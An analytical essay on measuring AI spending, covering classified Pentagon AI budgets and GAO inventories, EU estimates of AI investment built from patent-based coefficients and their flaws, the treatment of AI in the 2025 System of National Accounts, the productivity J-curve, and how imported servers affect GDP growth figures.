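Secrecy makes some AI spending impossible to categorise even when the amount is public. The Department of War says only that its $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and keeps the details classified. An analyst can count the whole sum as AI spending because "AI" is in the name, but cannot tell whether it will buy software, aircraft or computers.

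The public descriptions of other secret programmes do not mention AI. The same request includes $7.7 billion for satellites that detect and track aircraft by radar. AI could help pick out aircraft from the radar data, but the details are classified, so an outsider cannot tell whether it does. Counting the programme in full would add more than three times the amount requested for research on AI techniques, while leaving it out might miss one of the military's larger uses of AI. The budget also contains programmes whose funding amounts are secret, and a keyword search of public documents cannot find those amounts.

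### The Pentagon's own inventory

Officials with security clearance could in principle solve part of this problem. In late 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to compile a list of its AI projects, and the Joint AI Center, the department's coordinating office for AI, produced the first version in April 2021. The center searched the written justifications for the RDT&E and procurement budgets and found 685 projects.

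GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a February report on AI in weapon systems, shows how they were distributed:

| Organisation | Funded by RDT&E | Funded by procurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other defence bodies | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| Total | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The inventory left out classified projects and everything funded from operation and maintenance (O&M), because the justification documents for those budgets were not machine-readable. Officials expected to find more AI projects in O&M but could not estimate how many. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) pointed out that most of the listed projects were in research and development. This pattern was partly real, since GAO found that most of the military's AI for combat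 operations was still in development. But omitting O&M also leaves out many AI tools that staff already use, so the table exaggerates the share of research.

A count of projects does not measure spending, because a small study and a large drone programme each count as one. The Army's 232 projects could have cost less than the Air Force's 80. GAO found that the budget documents did not show how much of each project's cost went to AI, and concluded that the department could not identify its total AI funding. Official AI figures from that period are therefore difficult to check, and the same may well be true of the $1.8 billion for 2025.

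In a 2020 audit, the Pentagon's inspector general called for a standard definition of AI and a central repository of AI projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022) recommended a high-level plan or roadmap for preparing the department's AI inventory and AI budget data. GAO also examined nine of the Pentagon's AI strategies and related plans, and found that none fully described the resources and investments needed and four did not describe them at all.

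### Whether the gaps have been filled

The Pentagon has formally carried out GAO's recommendation. After a presidential order on AI in October 2023, the White House budget office asked the department for a plan to record its AI investments. The department supplied a roadmap with milestones and estimated completion dates, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. The Pentagon had also issued a common set of AI terms in September 2023, which should help different offices report the same kind of project in the same way.

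However, GAO had asked for a plan, so its decision to close the recommendation does not show that the Pentagon has completed the inventory. GAO's published update does not mention adding classified or O&M projects, or a method for separating AI costs from other project costs. When GAO studied AI purchases in 2026, it used a classified Defense Department list of just over 200 AI activities. That is far fewer than the 685 projects of 2021, so the two lists must differ in what they cover or in what they count as one activity. The evidence suggests that the Pentagon has better procedures than in 2021 but still lacks a reliable total.

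France offers a partial comparison, because its national AI strategy had a separate line for defence and security. The Cour des comptes traced €366 million on that line for 2018 to 2022, an average of about €73 million a year. This made the money easier to follow than AI spending inside American weapons programmes, but the line covers only what officials assigned to the strategy. If a French manufacturer added AI to a fighter aircraft under an ordinary defence contract, the cost would probably not appear there.

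The Pentagon's annual AI budget for 2025 is about 25 times the French figure using the Pentagon's total of $1.8 billion, and nearly 300 times using Deltek's total of $20.9 billion. These ratios ignore exchange rates and the difference in years. The French figure is more comparable to the Pentagon's total, because the French strategy's defence line does not include the full cost of every weapon that uses AI.

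## Estimating AI's share of economy-wide investment

Budgets and contract records cover only government spending. To compare whole economies, including companies, analysts can multiply broad spending totals by estimated AI shares, known as AI intensity coefficients. The European Commission and the OECD have both used this method, and their joint estimate for the EU in 2023 is €257 billion. This figure covers far more than AI software because they treat AI as a general-purpose technology.

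### AI as a general-purpose technology

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a general-purpose technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further innovation in the sectors that use it. Electricity is a standard example. Nuclear power is very important but has too few uses to qualify.

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, tested whether AI fits the description, using American patents from 1990 to 2019. They looked for signs of three features:

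- Growth: the number of AI patents, and of later patents that cite them, rises quickly.
- Generality: inventors in many different fields cite AI patents.
- Complementarity: patent offices file AI inventions under many other technologies as well.

Hötte and colleagues tested whether AI is a general-purpose technology using four sets of patents, each with its own definition of AI, and all four gave results consistent with one. But patents record what inventors work on, so this is better evidence of AI's reach than of its effect on productivity. They also report doubts about the concept. AI may be several technologies under one name, and countries without access to the critical parts could miss out on the benefits.

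If AI is a general-purpose technology, buying it is only part of the cost of using it. A hospital that buys software to read scans also has to organise its images, train its radiologists and change who checks what. *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies* (Nepelski and Sobolewski, 2020) therefore counts spending on skills, data, equipment and reorganisation as AI investment. It cites research suggesting that intangibles such as data, skills and reorganisation cost 2.7 to 4.1 times as much as the tangible assets.

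This is a good reason to include the radiologists' training, but it doesn't establish how much of the hospital's training budget to include. The problem gets worse as AI spreads, because once most training and equipment relate to AI, counting every complement comes close to counting all investment.

### From spending totals to an AI total

Nepelski and Sobolewski, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), added up ten kinds of spending across the economies of the 28 countries then in the EU. The total for 2018 was almost €2 trillion, or 12.3% of GDP. They then multiplied each kind of spending by its own coefficient and added up the results.

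Nepelski and Sobolewski used very small coefficients. They counted about 0.6% of each country's software spending as AI, because AI patents made up about 0.6% of the world's patents in information and communication technology (ICT). For spending on brands, product design and staff training, they used AI's share of all patents worldwide, about 0.1%. Their estimate for the whole EU was €7.0–8.4 billion.

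Fonteneau and colleagues kept the ten items and the multiplication but recalculated the coefficients, mostly from each country's own patents instead of the world's. These are their results for the EU's 27 members in 2023:

| Spending item | Source of the AI share | AI investment (€ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| ICT specialists' pay | AI specialists as a share of ICT specialists | 101.3 |
| Software and databases | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 67.0 |
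| Research and development | Mean of AI's shares of patents and of publications | 33.4 |
| Computer hardware | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 15.3 |
| Telecommunications equipment | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 13.1 |
| Organisational capital | AI's share of all patents | 11.2 |
| Brands | AI's share of all patents | 6.0 |
| Product design | AI's share of all patents | 5.7 |
| Staff training | AI's share of all patents | 3.7 |
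| University teachers' pay | AI's share of degree programmes | 0.3 |
| Total | | 257.0 |

Organisational capital is a firm's knowledge of how to run itself, built up through planning, supervision and management. Skills (the two pay items and training) make up 41% of the total, data and equipment 37%, R&D 13% and the remaining items 9%. Private industries account for 73% of the total. The published range is €220–294 billion.

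The largest item, ICT specialists' pay, depends on a particularly loose proxy. No official source counts AI specialists in each country, so Fonteneau and colleagues used the number of places on university courses with AI content, although many students on such courses will never work on AI. By this estimate, the share of ICT specialists who work on AI runs from zero in Slovenia to 57% in Romania.

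The pay totals behind this item also look high. Dividing Germany's €31.1 billion of AI pay by its coefficient of 24.3% gives €128 billion for all its ICT specialists. Nepelski and Sobolewski's total for 2018 was €67 billion. The French total also roughly doubled, from €68 billion to €134 billion. Hiring and higher wages could explain part of these increases. But Fonteneau and colleagues calculate labour costs separately for public and private industries and multiply them by the number of ICT specialists, without explaining how they divide the specialists between the two. If they used the full number both times, they counted every specialist twice, and the EU total is about €50 billion too high.

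### Country figures worked through

Germany shows how the method works for a large country. AI accounts for 2.5% of German patents and 15.1% of German scientific publications, and the mean of the two is 8.8%. This gives an estimate of €10.8 billion for AI research, which implies total research spending of about €123 billion. The estimate would be €3.1 billion using patents alone and €18.5 billion using publications alone. Taking the mean is a reasonable compromise, but it hides a sixfold difference between the two proxies.

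Lithuania's coefficient for software is 1.333. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate its AI software investment at €1,738 million, which implies that its investment in all software was €1,304 million. This impossible result arises because they define AI patents separately from ICT patents, so a patent can count as AI without counting as ICT. Lithuania had four AI patents for every three ICT patents. Capping the coefficient at 1 would remove the contradiction, but it would still treat all of Lithuania's software investment as AI investment.

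Other coefficients fall within the possible range but are hard to believe. Greece's is 0.831 and Finland's is 0.087, which implies that Greek software spending is almost ten times as AI-intensive as Finnish software spending.

Small numbers of patents probably explain the extremes. In Croatia, AI patents equal 0.500 of ICT patents and 0.077 of all patents. The smallest whole numbers that fit both ratios are one AI patent, two ICT patents and 13 patents in total. The real counts may be a few times larger, but with numbers this small, one more AI patent application could add a third or more to Croatia's estimated AI software investment.

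Slovenia has the opposite problem, because its coefficients for AI patents and AI specialists are both zero, which makes eight of the ten items zero. The other two are €69.3 million for research, based on AI's 13% share of Slovenian publications, and €0.1 million for university teachers. Slovenia's total is €69 million, compared with €1,234 million for Croatia. In Nepelski and Sobolewski's data for 2018, the two countries spent similar amounts on software, hardware and telecommunications equipment, about €0.9 billion in Slovenia and €1.0 billion in Croatia. The newer method counts half of this kind of spending as AI in Croatia and none of it in Slovenia.

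Matea Cvjetković used these numbers in an analysis published by the IPF, a Croatian public finance institute. The analysis finds that Croatia puts a larger share of its AI investment into data and equipment than the EU does, and a smaller share into skills and research. Cvjetković warns that Croatia may lack the knowledge to use its equipment well, and recommends directing more money to skills and research.

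The estimates are weak evidence that Croatia needs more skills, though it may well need them. Data and equipment make up 45% of the Croatian total because of the coefficient of 0.500. With the average coefficient for EU countries, 0.279, their share would drop to 31%, below the EU's 37%. The share of skills would rise from 34% to 42%, slightly above the EU's, and only the finding about research would still hold.

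### Whether demand mirrors supply

The method needs two assumptions to get from patents to spending. The first is that AI's share of spending matches its share of the products available, so if 20% of software products include AI, about 20% of software spending is on AI. Nepelski and Sobolewski call both assumptions "quite strong" and give hype as one reason the first might fail. If companies rush to buy AI, its share of spending will be higher than its share of products.

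The first assumption also contains an attribution rule. It counts the full price of any product that includes AI as AI spending, such as a word processor with an AI writing assistant. The coefficient here applies the whole-programme rule to every product with an AI feature, although it looks like a fixed share.

Imports are a more serious problem for small countries. A Slovenian factory can buy AI software from an American or German company, regardless of what Slovenian inventors have patented. European buyers have good reason to look abroad. According to *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents from 2010 to 2023, China leads in the number of patents and the United States in their influence, while Europe has a limited share. Nepelski and Sobolewski's worldwide patent share is less up to date than the newer coefficients, but it accounts for imports better because it is based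 on the assumption that every country buys from the same world market.

In an OECD survey of Slovenia, Russo, Mollins and Rispal report that businesses there took up AI unusually fast and were among the leading adopters by 2024. Most of them use ready-made commercial products. But the same survey, citing the source of the €69 million estimate, reports that Slovenia's AI investment per person in 2023 was the lowest in the EU.

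Russo and Mollins, who wrote the survey with a third researcher, also worked on that estimate. They suggest that investment may be low because Slovenian firms rely on cloud services, run small pilots and have limited access to finance. These explanations are plausible, especially the first, since renting an AI service is usually a running cost instead of an investment. Slovenia also had no recorded venture capital investment in AI in 2024 or 2025. But because the patent coefficient was zero, the method would have produced an estimate of zero for AI software even if every Slovenian firm had bought an expensive AI system.

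Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates capture imported ICT services poorly and that countries without AI patents get no AI investment in the items that depend on patents. Slovakia and Romania are in the same position as Slovenia, although both have a positive share of AI specialists.

### Whether patents mirror supply

The second assumption is that patents reflect the value of products on the market, so that if 15% of software patents involve AI, so does about 15% of the value of software. But a patent may protect a product that sells in millions or one that nobody ever makes. Companies also keep some AI methods secret or release them as open-source software. The JRC added publications to its research coefficient because many AI technologies are not patentable, but it made no similar correction for software.

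Definitions of an AI patent also differ widely. Hötte and colleagues compared four, based on keywords, citations of scientific papers, the World Intellectual Property Organization's classification, and a method from the US patent office. The keyword search found 54,000 AI patents, while the patent office's method found 595,000. Of the 732,000 patents that met at least one definition, only 1.4% met all four.

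AI's share of all American patents in 2019 was between 3% and 17%, depending on which of four definitions is used. An analyst who used these shares as coefficients for €100 billion of spending could report €3 billion or €17 billion of AI investment. The choice of definition also affects estimated growth, because AI patenting is accelerating under two of the definitions and has slowed in recent years under the other two.

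The newer European coefficients use the method in OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025). This method counts all patents in core classes, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and patents in related classes if their titles or abstracts contain AI terms. Combining classes and keywords should catch inventions that either would miss alone. However, in *From Frameworks to Factories*, Warso and Keseru (2026) point out that the technology sector has increasingly replaced specific terms such as "computer vision" with a general "AI" label. If patent applicants do the same, a keyword search may record some growth that comes only from relabelling.

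### A fall in investment that came from patents

Fonteneau and colleagues also produced a series for 2015 to 2023, leaving out ICT specialists and university teachers because their coefficients exist for only one year. Estimated AI investment in data and equipment rose from about €20 billion in 2015 to just under €100 billion in 2023, despite a fall in the final year. AI investment in brands, design and organisational capital also fell that year. The researchers attribute both declines largely to a lower share of AI patents.

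Suppose a country's software spending rises from €100 billion to €108 billion, while the ratio of AI patents to ICT patents falls from 30% to 26%. Estimated AI software investment then falls from €30 billion to €28.1 billion, although companies may have bought more AI than before. Inventors may also have filed more AI patents, because the ratio falls whenever other ICT patents grow faster.

The decline is especially doubtful because it falls in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies were starting to experiment with generative AI. Patent records take so long to become complete that the latest coefficients come from applications filed in 2021. The estimate for 2023 therefore combines that year's spending with patent data from before the generative AI boom.

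Changes in the patent share can also produce growth that looks like a change in policy or business strategy. Between 2019 and 2023, estimated AI investment rose by 154% in telecommunications equipment, 142% in software and 107% in hardware. The paper suggests that 5G networks and high-performance computing drove the increase in telecommunications equipment. However, all three estimates use the same coefficient in each country, so a higher ratio of AI patents to ICT patents raises all of them, even if total investment in these items does not change.

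The shared coefficients also make the evidence for complementary investment harder to interpret. The paper finds a correlation of 0.92 between AI investment in staff training and in research, and concludes that countries tend to invest in several areas together. They may do so, but the two estimates would tend to move together even if the underlying spending did not, because the training coefficient, AI's share of patents, is also half of the research coefficient. If the correlations use national totals instead of amounts per person, differences in the size of economies will also raise them.

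### How much the robustness checks can show

Fonteneau and colleagues tested their results in two ways. The first test reduced the role of patents by averaging them with other proxies. For software and equipment, they used the mean of the patent ratio and the share of AI specialists. They added publications for training, and university programmes for brands, design and organisational capital. The EU total fell by 6%, to €242 billion.

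A change of 6% is reassuringly small, but the test left the coefficients for ICT specialists, research and university teachers as they were. Those items make up 53% of the total and could not move. The rest fell by 13%, and some national totals changed far more:

| Country | Original estimate (€ millions) | With other coefficients (€ millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59,230 | 61,821 | +4% |
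| France | 44,077 | 36,702 | −17% |
| Netherlands | 24,340 | 19,456 | −20% |
| Italy | 21,214 | 23,650 | +11% |
| Greece | 6,600 | 4,266 | −35% |
| Lithuania | 3,851 | 2,470 | −36% |
| Romania | 3,779 | 6,676 | +77% |
| Slovenia | 69 | 94 | +36% |

The Netherlands and Italy swap places, and Romania overtakes Greece. The new Romanian figure isn't obviously better, because it depends on the claim that 57% of the country's ICT specialists work on AI. Slovenia is still estimated to have no AI software, because both proxies in its software coefficient are zero.

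The second test produced the published range of €220–294 billion. For each coefficient *c*, Fonteneau and colleagues measured how much it differs between countries, using the standard deviation *s*, and calculated:

**Low estimate = c × (1 − s)**

**High estimate = c × (1 + s)**

The formula gives a small coefficient a small range even if it varies widely in relative terms, because *s* is in the same units as the coefficient. On average, AI accounts for 3.1% of a country's patents, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, or 0.024. The formula multiplies 3.1% by 0.976 and 1.024, which gives a range of roughly 3.0% to 3.1%. A range of one standard deviation either side of the average would be 0.7% to 5.4%.

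As a result, the range for research and brands is very narrow. Data and equipment vary by about 25% either way and specialists' pay by about 12%, and these two categories account for almost the entire published range. The estimate for German research hardly changes, although patents and publications give figures that differ by a factor of six. Because a coefficient of zero stays at zero, Slovenia has the narrowest range in the EU, at 2.4% either way, even though its estimate is among the least credible.

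The range also leaves out errors in the spending totals, where Fonteneau and colleagues had to fill many gaps. They forecast 2023 spending on brands, design, training and organisational capital from figures that ended in 2021, and estimated the public part of Germany's hardware spending from the pattern in Austria and Sweden. For degree programmes, they compared the AI courses listed on a website for English-language degrees with an assumed 200 courses per university. This method favours countries that teach in English, such as Ireland and Malta, though the item is too small to affect the EU total much.

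Irish investment figures can rise without any new research in Ireland when a company transfers ownership of its research results to an Irish subsidiary. *AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) linked earlier jumps in the Irish figures to multinational companies that moved assets or sales proceeds to their subsidiaries there. Such transfers could affect Ireland's estimated AI investment per person, which is the highest in the EU at more than €1,600, because research makes up almost half of it.

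The range of €220–294 billion therefore shows how the total changes under one adjustment of the coefficients. It is not a confidence interval, and the earlier European estimates suggest that the uncertainty is far greater than this range implies.

### The gap from the earlier estimates

Evas and colleagues used the JRC's version of the method to estimate that the EU invested €12.7–16 billion in AI in 2020. The estimate for 2023 is 16 to 20 times as high. Growth over three years can't explain much of this difference, because data and equipment alone came to about €20 billion in 2015 in the newer series, more than the JRC's total for all ten items in 2020.

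Most of the gap comes from the coefficients:

| Coefficient | JRC estimate for 2020 | OECD and Commission estimate for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents relative to ICT patents | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| AI's share of all patents (for brands, design and training) | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| AI specialists among ICT specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| AI programmes among university programmes | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The newer figures are averages across EU countries, as are the JRC's figures for specialists and programmes. The JRC's two patent shares are worldwide.

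French software spending shows how much the choice of coefficient affects the estimate. The newer method uses a coefficient of 20.7% and gives €18.9 billion of AI software, which implies total software spending of about €91 billion. Applying the JRC's coefficient to the same total gives €1.2 billion.

Several differences in method pushed the patent coefficients up. The JRC searched patent titles and descriptions for AI terms and averaged the results over 2010 to 2018 for its high estimate and 2000 to 2018 for its low one. The newer method adds whole patent classes and uses only data from 2021, when AI patents were more common than in the 2000s. It also draws on patents from the international application system, which may attract a different mix of inventions. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

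To measure the share of AI specialists, the JRC estimated how many people had recently graduated from AI programmes. Fonteneau and colleagues counted places on any course with AI content, which is a much larger number. Germany's share was 0.8% in the JRC's first report and is 24.3% now. The coefficient for university programmes fell, but it applies to too little money to make a difference.

It is unclear which total is more accurate. The JRC's share of 1.31% was probably too low for 2023, if only because it is an average that includes years when AI was much less common. A share of 27.9% seems high for a period when many companies were only starting to use AI. The two coefficients also measure somewhat different things, as the low one is closer to the share of ICT inventions that are mainly about AI, and the high one to the share that involve AI in some way.

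The gap matters for the EU's target of €20 billion of AI investment a year. Evas and colleagues found that the EU had reached 64–80% of the target in 2020. OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* states that the EU had "largely met" it by 2023, which understates the result if investment was almost 13 times the target. On the newer figures, investment in data and equipment alone had reached about €20 billion by 2015, three years before the Commission set the target. The Commission clearly meant something narrower by AI investment, so the new total cannot show whether the EU met the target as intended.

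### The case for using the method anyway

Fonteneau and colleagues are open about most of these weaknesses. They describe their results as broad estimates that show both the strengths and the limits of the approach, and they publish the coefficients, so an outsider can find the problem with Lithuania. The OECD calls the method experimental. The main argument for it is that companies rarely publish their AI spending and no other method covers both public and private investment in every EU country. Counting contracts or grants would leave out most of the private sector, and Warso and Keseru found no consistent EU-wide system for tagging even public AI spending.

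Comparisons between large economies seem more reliable than the totals. In the JRC's figures, American AI investment in research, data and equipment together was 2.0 times the EU's in 2020. In the newer figures, it was 2.4 times the EU's in 2023, although the amounts in euros are more than ten times as high. Britain's investment was 14% of the EU's in the JRC's figures and is 22% in the newer ones. If a method overstates every country's investment by a similar proportion, the ratios between countries can still be roughly right. However, American and European patent rules differ, and any bias this creates would also affect the ratios.

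The same defence does not work for small countries, where the errors differ in direction. Few people would accept that Croatia invests almost 18 times as much in AI as Slovenia, and using a common method does not make the comparison fair when a handful of patents determines the result. Averaging patents over several years would help, as would returning to worldwide shares for products that countries mostly import. Neither change would require new data from companies.

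The NCSES survey of American companies provides a rough check on the research estimates. The software coefficients have no equivalent check, and software accounts for €67 billion of the EU total.

The OECD plans to update the estimates for 2024 and 2025 and is considering better coefficients and a separate treatment of imports and exports. If it changes the coefficients, it will need to recalculate the earlier years so that the revision does not look like a rise or fall in investment.

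## AI in the national accounts

Analysts estimate AI investment with coefficients because the national accounts, the statistics behind GDP, have no line for it. That should change over the next few years. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts (SNA), which lists AI as an asset for the first time. Countries that follow it will publish their own figures for AI investment. These will still exclude much of what companies and governments spend on AI, because that spending counts as a running cost.

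### Investment and running costs

The national accounts count only assets used for more than a year as investment, such as a bakery's oven. Anything a business uses up sooner, such as the bakery's flour and most services it rents, is intermediate consumption, or a running cost. This classification also affects GDP, which is consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. GDP does not count running costs separately because the price of the bread already includes them.

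If a company trains its own AI model, it creates an asset for its own use, and its spending on the model counts as investment even though nobody has sold anything. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a telecommunications company that builds an AI customer service program with its own staff. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, where they work, would record $50 of R&D and $50 of software, and GDP would rise by $100. Renting computers for the training can also count as investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, use the example of OpenAI training a new model on Amazon's cloud. The cost is investment in intellectual property if OpenAI books it as R&D.

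If the company buys servers instead, the 100 is investment in equipment. When the servers come from abroad, the accounts also subtract 100 as imports, so GDP does not rise.

Renting cloud computing to run a finished model is normally a running cost, and the investment belongs to the cloud provider that bought the servers. *Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft chapter for the new SNA, makes an exception when a customer has a long contract for a dedicated server and bears the operating risk. The accounts then treat the customer as the server's owner.

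A monthly chatbot subscription also counts as a running cost, but a software licence lasting more than a year counts as an asset. For practical reasons, the draft also treats one-year licences that renew automatically as assets. A company that switches from monthly payments to a rolling annual licence could therefore appear to start investing in AI, even though its staff use the same chatbot as before.

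| What the company spends 100 on | Entry in the accounts | Added to investment | Added directly to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training its own model, using domestic staff and computers | Own production of R&D and software | 100 | 100 |
| Imported servers | Equipment, minus imports | 100 | 0 |
| Cloud computing to run a model | Running cost | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly chatbot subscription | Running cost | 0 | 0 |

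The last two purchases still count towards GDP indirectly. In another of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI provider and $75 from the software company. But the accounts record the $100 as investment in ordinary custom software, without showing that AI helped to write it.

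The treatment also depends on who pays. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, so it adds to GDP directly. Carpinelli and colleagues class the Defense Department's use of Microsoft's cloud to run its own models as government consumption, which adds to GDP but not to investment. A ministry that replaces its own servers with a cloud contract will therefore seem to cut its investment in AI, even if it runs more AI than before.

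The national accounts mostly don't record embedded AI as the buyer's asset. According to *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the guidance note behind the new rules, a farmer's purchase of an autonomous tractor counts as a tractor, and the AI asset stays with the firm that owns the software. The ministry's finished drones would likewise count as equipment. If the software company keeps the rights to the autonomy software, the accounts could show AI investment by that company and none by the ministry that paid for it.

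### What the 2025 SNA changes

The new SNA has an asset class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems", which lists AI as an "of which" item. A country might report 50 billion of software investment, of which 8 billion is AI. The separate AI item doesn't add to total investment, because statisticians already counted AI programs as software.

Separating the 8 billion from the 50 will be hard. When the United Nations consulted countries on the proposal, several said that AI is difficult to tell from other software in practice, and countries agreed less on the "of which" item than on the definition of AI. The draft chapter only encourages countries to report AI separately. Shortly before the new SNA was adopted, Highfill and colleagues wrote that they did not view AI as a type of asset. In their view, work on AI leads companies to invest in other assets, such as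 R&D and software.

The treatment of data affects the AI figure as well. Suppose a company spends 400 million on a model: 250 on computing, 100 on researchers' pay and 50 on collecting and labelling training data. Once the model is in use, it also needs a live data feed that costs 30 a year. The guidance note would split the spending like this:

- 350 is the cost of the AI asset.
- 50 goes under data, a separate asset class. Including it in both classes would count it twice.
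- The 30 a year is a running cost, because a data service of this kind usually has other customers too.

The draft chapter makes an exception for training data that nobody can use again. In that case, the company could include the 50 in the cost of the AI, which would come to 400. Two countries with identical companies could report AI investment that differs by 14%, depending on whether their statisticians think the data could be reused. The total for software and data together would be the same in both.

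AI also differs from most assets in that it can get better with use. The accounts record no new investment when a model learns from experience, since the cost is likely to be small. Statisticians can instead assume that the model will last longer and so write it off more slowly.

Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under the new rules by 2029 or 2030, with tentative figures from the most advanced statistical offices before then.

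### Why cost can understate a model's value

Companies rarely sell a frontier model outright, so there is usually no market price to record. Statisticians instead add up the costs of making the model and apply a mark-up to approximate its market value. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this to produce conservative estimates, and report that experts still disagree about how large the mark-up should be.

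With a mark-up of 10%, the model that cost 350 million would enter the accounts as an investment of 385 million. The accounts would show the same amount whether the model later earned its owner 2 billion in profit or turned out to be useless.

The accounts undervalue successful models and overvalue failed ones, so these errors partly cancel. If companies earned only normal profits across all their attempts, total cost would approximate total value. If a few developers earned far more from their successes than they lost on their failures, total cost would understate total value. The extra earnings would appear in GDP later, as sales of AI services, but the earlier investment would still be understated.

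Falling costs also make AI investment harder to measure. If better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality, recorded investment in such a model halves too. Statisticians can correct for this with a price index that falls by half, but Highfill and colleagues note that government agencies do not yet collect prices specifically for AI products. The Peterson Institute's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* argues that conventional GDP statistics miss most of the AI economy's growth, and proposes a separate measure, "AI GDP".

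### The productivity J-curve

The new SNA still won't count as investment what a company spends on retraining staff and reorganising around AI. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how leaving out such spending distorts productivity figures when a general-purpose technology arrives, a pattern they called the productivity J-curve.

A hypothetical company with 100 workers normally produces 1,000 a year. For two years, its staff spend a tenth of their time learning to use AI and redesigning how the company works. The company benefits from this work in the fourth year.

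| Year | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Full output | Measured output per worker | Full output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1,060 | 0 | 1,060 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year, although the staff are as productive as before, because they are making something the accounts leave out. In the fourth year, measured productivity rises by 18%, while the true increase is 6%.

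Even the 6% can mislead. Economists often calculate total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital combined. They would see no new capital in this company and credit the extra 60 to greater efficiency. But the company has built up 200 of know-how, and if 60 a year is a normal return on it, efficiency hasn't improved.

The upswing can also take a long time to arrive. If the company kept spending 100 a year on reorganisation, its measured output in the fourth year would be 960, still below where it started.

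The American evidence so far fits both the early part of the curve and the view that AI has not yet done much for productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives report larger productivity gains from AI than those measured. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is still small, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, calculates that output per hour rose by 2.5% over the past year, compared with an average of 1.6% a year over the past 20 years. He attributes the increase to heavier use of existing factories, servers and hotel rooms (Axios, 2026).

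Alex Imas argued in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that a large upward revision to the official figures showed signs of gains from AI. BEA's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

The J-curve makes this dispute hard to settle, because one would expect weak productivity figures both from a company building up valuable know-how and from one wasting its money. Telling them apart would require measuring spending on training and reorganisation directly. The patent shares that Fonteneau and colleagues apply to such spending are a poor guide to how much a company has reorganised.

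### Why imported chips have to come out

The American accounts show a boom in spending on computers. Carpinelli and colleagues report that business investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of that year.

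This does not mean that AI was responsible for almost all American growth, although many readers took it that way. GDP measures what a country produces, and most AI servers come from abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and much of the server assembly takes place in countries such as Mexico. When an American company buys a $4 million server from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $4 million. The GDP calculation subtracts imports to remove the foreign production included in the investment figure, not because imports harm the economy.

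Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment, net of technology imports, added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Without subtracting imports, the first-quarter figure is more than 1 point. They put the net contribution at around 20% of growth on average, though their quarterly figures imply about 15% (1.1 of 7.5 points). Consumer spending added far more in the second and third quarters.

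The timing of imports can distort these figures. Computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, more than twice as fast as computer investment. Some of those computers may have gone into warehouses first. GDP counts stocks of unsold goods separately, so subtracting every imported computer from that quarter's investment would make AI's contribution look too small.

### How the Federal Reserve economists calculate it

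Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. Leaving out a small adjustment for compounding, they calculate each category's contribution to annualised growth as:

**Contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × quarterly growth after inflation**

If computer investment is 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter, it adds 0.4 percentage points to annualised GDP growth. If computer imports are 0.8% of GDP and grow by 12% in the same quarter, they subtract 0.38 points, leaving a net contribution of about 0.02 points.

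Households, however, buy some of the imported computers, and those purchases do not count as investment. The accounts do not separate the two uses, so Soto and colleagues multiply the computer imports by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, the subtraction in the example would fall to 0.23 and the net contribution would be 0.17. But businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers than of imported goods in general. If they bought 90% of the imported computers, the net contribution would be only 0.05, less than a third of the 0.17 estimate.

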